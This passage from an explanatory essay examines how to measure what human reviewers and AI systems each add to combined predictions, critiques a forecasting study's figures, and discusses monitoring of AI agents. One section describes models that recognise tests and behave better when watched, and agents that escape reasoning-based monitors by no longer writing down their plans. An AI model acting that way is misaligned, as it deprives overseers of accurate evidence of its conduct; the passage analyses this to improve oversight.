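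The regression example shows how much this can matter. Suppose each AI's correlation with the panel's ratings falls by 0.20 on new traffic, to 0.40 for AI 1 and 0.30 for AI 2, and nothing else changes. The table gives the reduction in average squared error compared with the reviewer alone.

| | AI 1 | AI 2 |
|---|---|---|
| In the original test | 0.123 | 0.205 |
| After the fall, with the old weights | −0.074 | 0.023 |
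| After the fall, with cautious weights | 0.005 | 0.063 |

With the old weights, AI 1 would now make the predictions worse than the reviewer's own. The cautious weights are chosen on the assumption that the fall will happen, and they guarantee at least the gain in the last row. That gain is the squared semipartial correlation, calculated with the lowest correlation the company thinks possible. For AI 1, the guaranteed gain is almost zero because AI 1 overlaps so much with the reviewer.

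Byun and Wilder prove a similar result for yes-or-no decisions. Their rule overrides the human only when doing so would be justified at every level of AI quality that the overseer considers possible. In all these results, though, the overseer must already know how human judgments relate to the truth and to the AI's output, and those relationships can also change on new traffic.

### A doubtful set of forecasts

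Byun and Wilder's discouraging ForecastBench result needs checking. They found that GPT-5's errors had a correlation of 0.96 with the experts' and that its forecasts added nothing. The data covered 181 questions and 7,383 human forecasts. The average squared error was 0.514 for the experts and 0.451 for GPT-5. If outcomes run from 0 to 1, both did far worse than someone who answered 50% to every question, whose error would be at most 0.25.

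Stranger still, one prompt told GPT-5 to give a deliberately unreasonable forecast, in the opposite direction from typical forecasters. Its error fell to 0.216.

The paper doesn't explain the human figure. The outcomes may have been coded backwards, so that events which happened counted as not having happened. Two good forecasters would then both seem badly wrong in the same direction on nearly every question, and their errors would have a correlation close to 1 even if their real mistakes were unrelated. Recalibration would hide the coding error, because a fitted line can slope downwards. The error might also explain why the AI added nothing. The version of the combination rule that the researchers describe for their simulations gives no weight to an AI whose signal seems to point the wrong way.

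A coding fault is only a guess, and the questions might instead be an unusual set on which nearly everyone was confidently wrong. Either way, the 0.96 is poor evidence of how much an AI could add to competent forecasters, and the fall in human error from 0.514 to 0.154 is poor evidence of how much recalibration usually helps.

The other dataset, from Time-Sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences (TESS), has no such obvious problem. People and GPT-5-mini predicted the size of the effects in 43 TESS survey experiments. But the 3% gain from combining their predictions has no published margin of error, and with so few experiments it could be luck.

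### Carrying an equation to new topics

The TESS data also show that an equation for combining human and AI predictions can transfer badly to a new topic. Byun and Wilder left out one topic at a time, fitted the equation on the others, and tested it on the missing one. They compared it with an equation fitted on part of the missing topic.

| TESS topic | Error with equation from other topics | Error with equation from same topic |
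|---|---|---|
| Framing | 0.0123 | 0.0120 |
| Transgender rights | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| Sexual misconduct credibility | 0.0205 | 0.0133 |
| Immigration attitudes | 0.0029 | 0.0005 |

The first two topics showed almost no loss, but on immigration attitudes the transferred equation had about six times the error of the local one.

It would be useful to predict such failures before the outcomes are known. The researchers tried a statistic based only on how the human and AI predictions vary together, but it did not reliably predict them. The statistic changed most for studies of political representation, where the transferred equation did slightly better than the local one.

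These comparisons test the whole equation, including its intercept and the weight on the human predictions, so they don't show whether the AI's contribution or another part failed to transfer. The chatbot company could find out by fitting two equations on old topics, one with the AI and one without, and comparing their errors on a new topic. If it did this for several topics, it could report the range of increments as well as the average.

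### Models that suspect a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, so the measured increment may not hold in ordinary use. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's outputs mention the possibility of being in an evaluation significantly more often than earlier models' outputs did.

This matters particularly for monitors. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that developers typically use one AI agent to watch another by reading its actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them. The accompanying report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), calls an agent monitorable to the extent that monitors can catch it doing something undesirable. The researchers' tests of models before release indicate that many of the properties that make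 this possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

Suppose a company stages a test in which an agent takes 100 harmful actions. The overseer catches 50 by reading the action log, and an AI monitor catches 30 more, 24 of them only because the agent wrote down its plan. If agents in ordinary use stop writing such plans, the overseer will still catch 50, but the monitor will add only 6 instead of 30.

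An evaluation can also underestimate a monitor's value. An agent that suspects it is being tested may behave so well that the monitor has almost nothing to catch. The monitor would then seem useless, even if the same agent did more harm when it thought it wasn't being tested.

*Evaluation Cards* includes controls for evaluation awareness in its checklist. One such control would be to calculate the increment separately for runs in which the model says it suspects a test and runs in which it doesn't, although a model may suspect a test without saying so. It is safer to measure the increment on real work, where there is no staged scenario for the agent to recognise. The overseer can record a verdict on each case before opening the monitor's report, and still get every warning. A panel can later investigate a random sample of the cases.

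### Teams and automation

Some researchers want human–AI teams to become the normal unit of evaluation, partly because of incentives. Developers work to improve the scores they publish, and a score for the AI alone gives them no credit if the AI asks a user a good question, shows evidence in a form that people can check, or admits uncertainty at the right moment. Testing the AI alone may therefore push developers towards AI that replaces people rather than AI that makes people better at their work. These researchers also point out that misuse usually involves a person and an AI together, so such tests can understate the danger.

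A good deal of evidence also favours automation. In the meta-analysis of 106 experiments, human-AI combinations did worse on average than the better of the person and the AI alone, and in the venture tournament the best investor's ranking added almost nothing to Gemini's. People are also slow, expensive and inconsistent. If the AI is much better than its overseer, asking the overseer to approve every answer may only add delay and mistakes.

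Both groups can keep their preferred tests. Developers can score every version of an AI on its own, since this is quick and cheap. They can then try promising versions on simulated users and save trials with real people for systems close to release. Simulated users are a poor substitute for people at that last stage because they probably don't get tired or biased in the same ways.

The reverse increment is relevant to the two groups' disagreement because it could support either side. A company that wants to keep its reviewers should be prepared to find that they add nothing. One that wants to remove them should show that they add little, using enough cases to detect a small contribution and weighting errors to reflect how bad a missed danger is.

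Whether human review is worthwhile will sometimes depend on how harmful the errors are and how much time the review takes. Suppose the chatbot company's next checker also catches 50 of the 60 dangers that only the reviewers used to catch. The reviewers would now spend about 36 hours finding the other ten, and would raise 20 false alarms. Ignoring their extra flags would improve accuracy, because 20 of the 30 would be wrong. But if a missed danger counts as a loss of 7 and a false alarm as a loss of 3, acting on those flags does slightly more good than harm, before counting the reviewers' wages. Catching ten dangerous drug doses might be worth 36 hours of work, but catching ten pieces of mildly bad advice probably wouldn't be.
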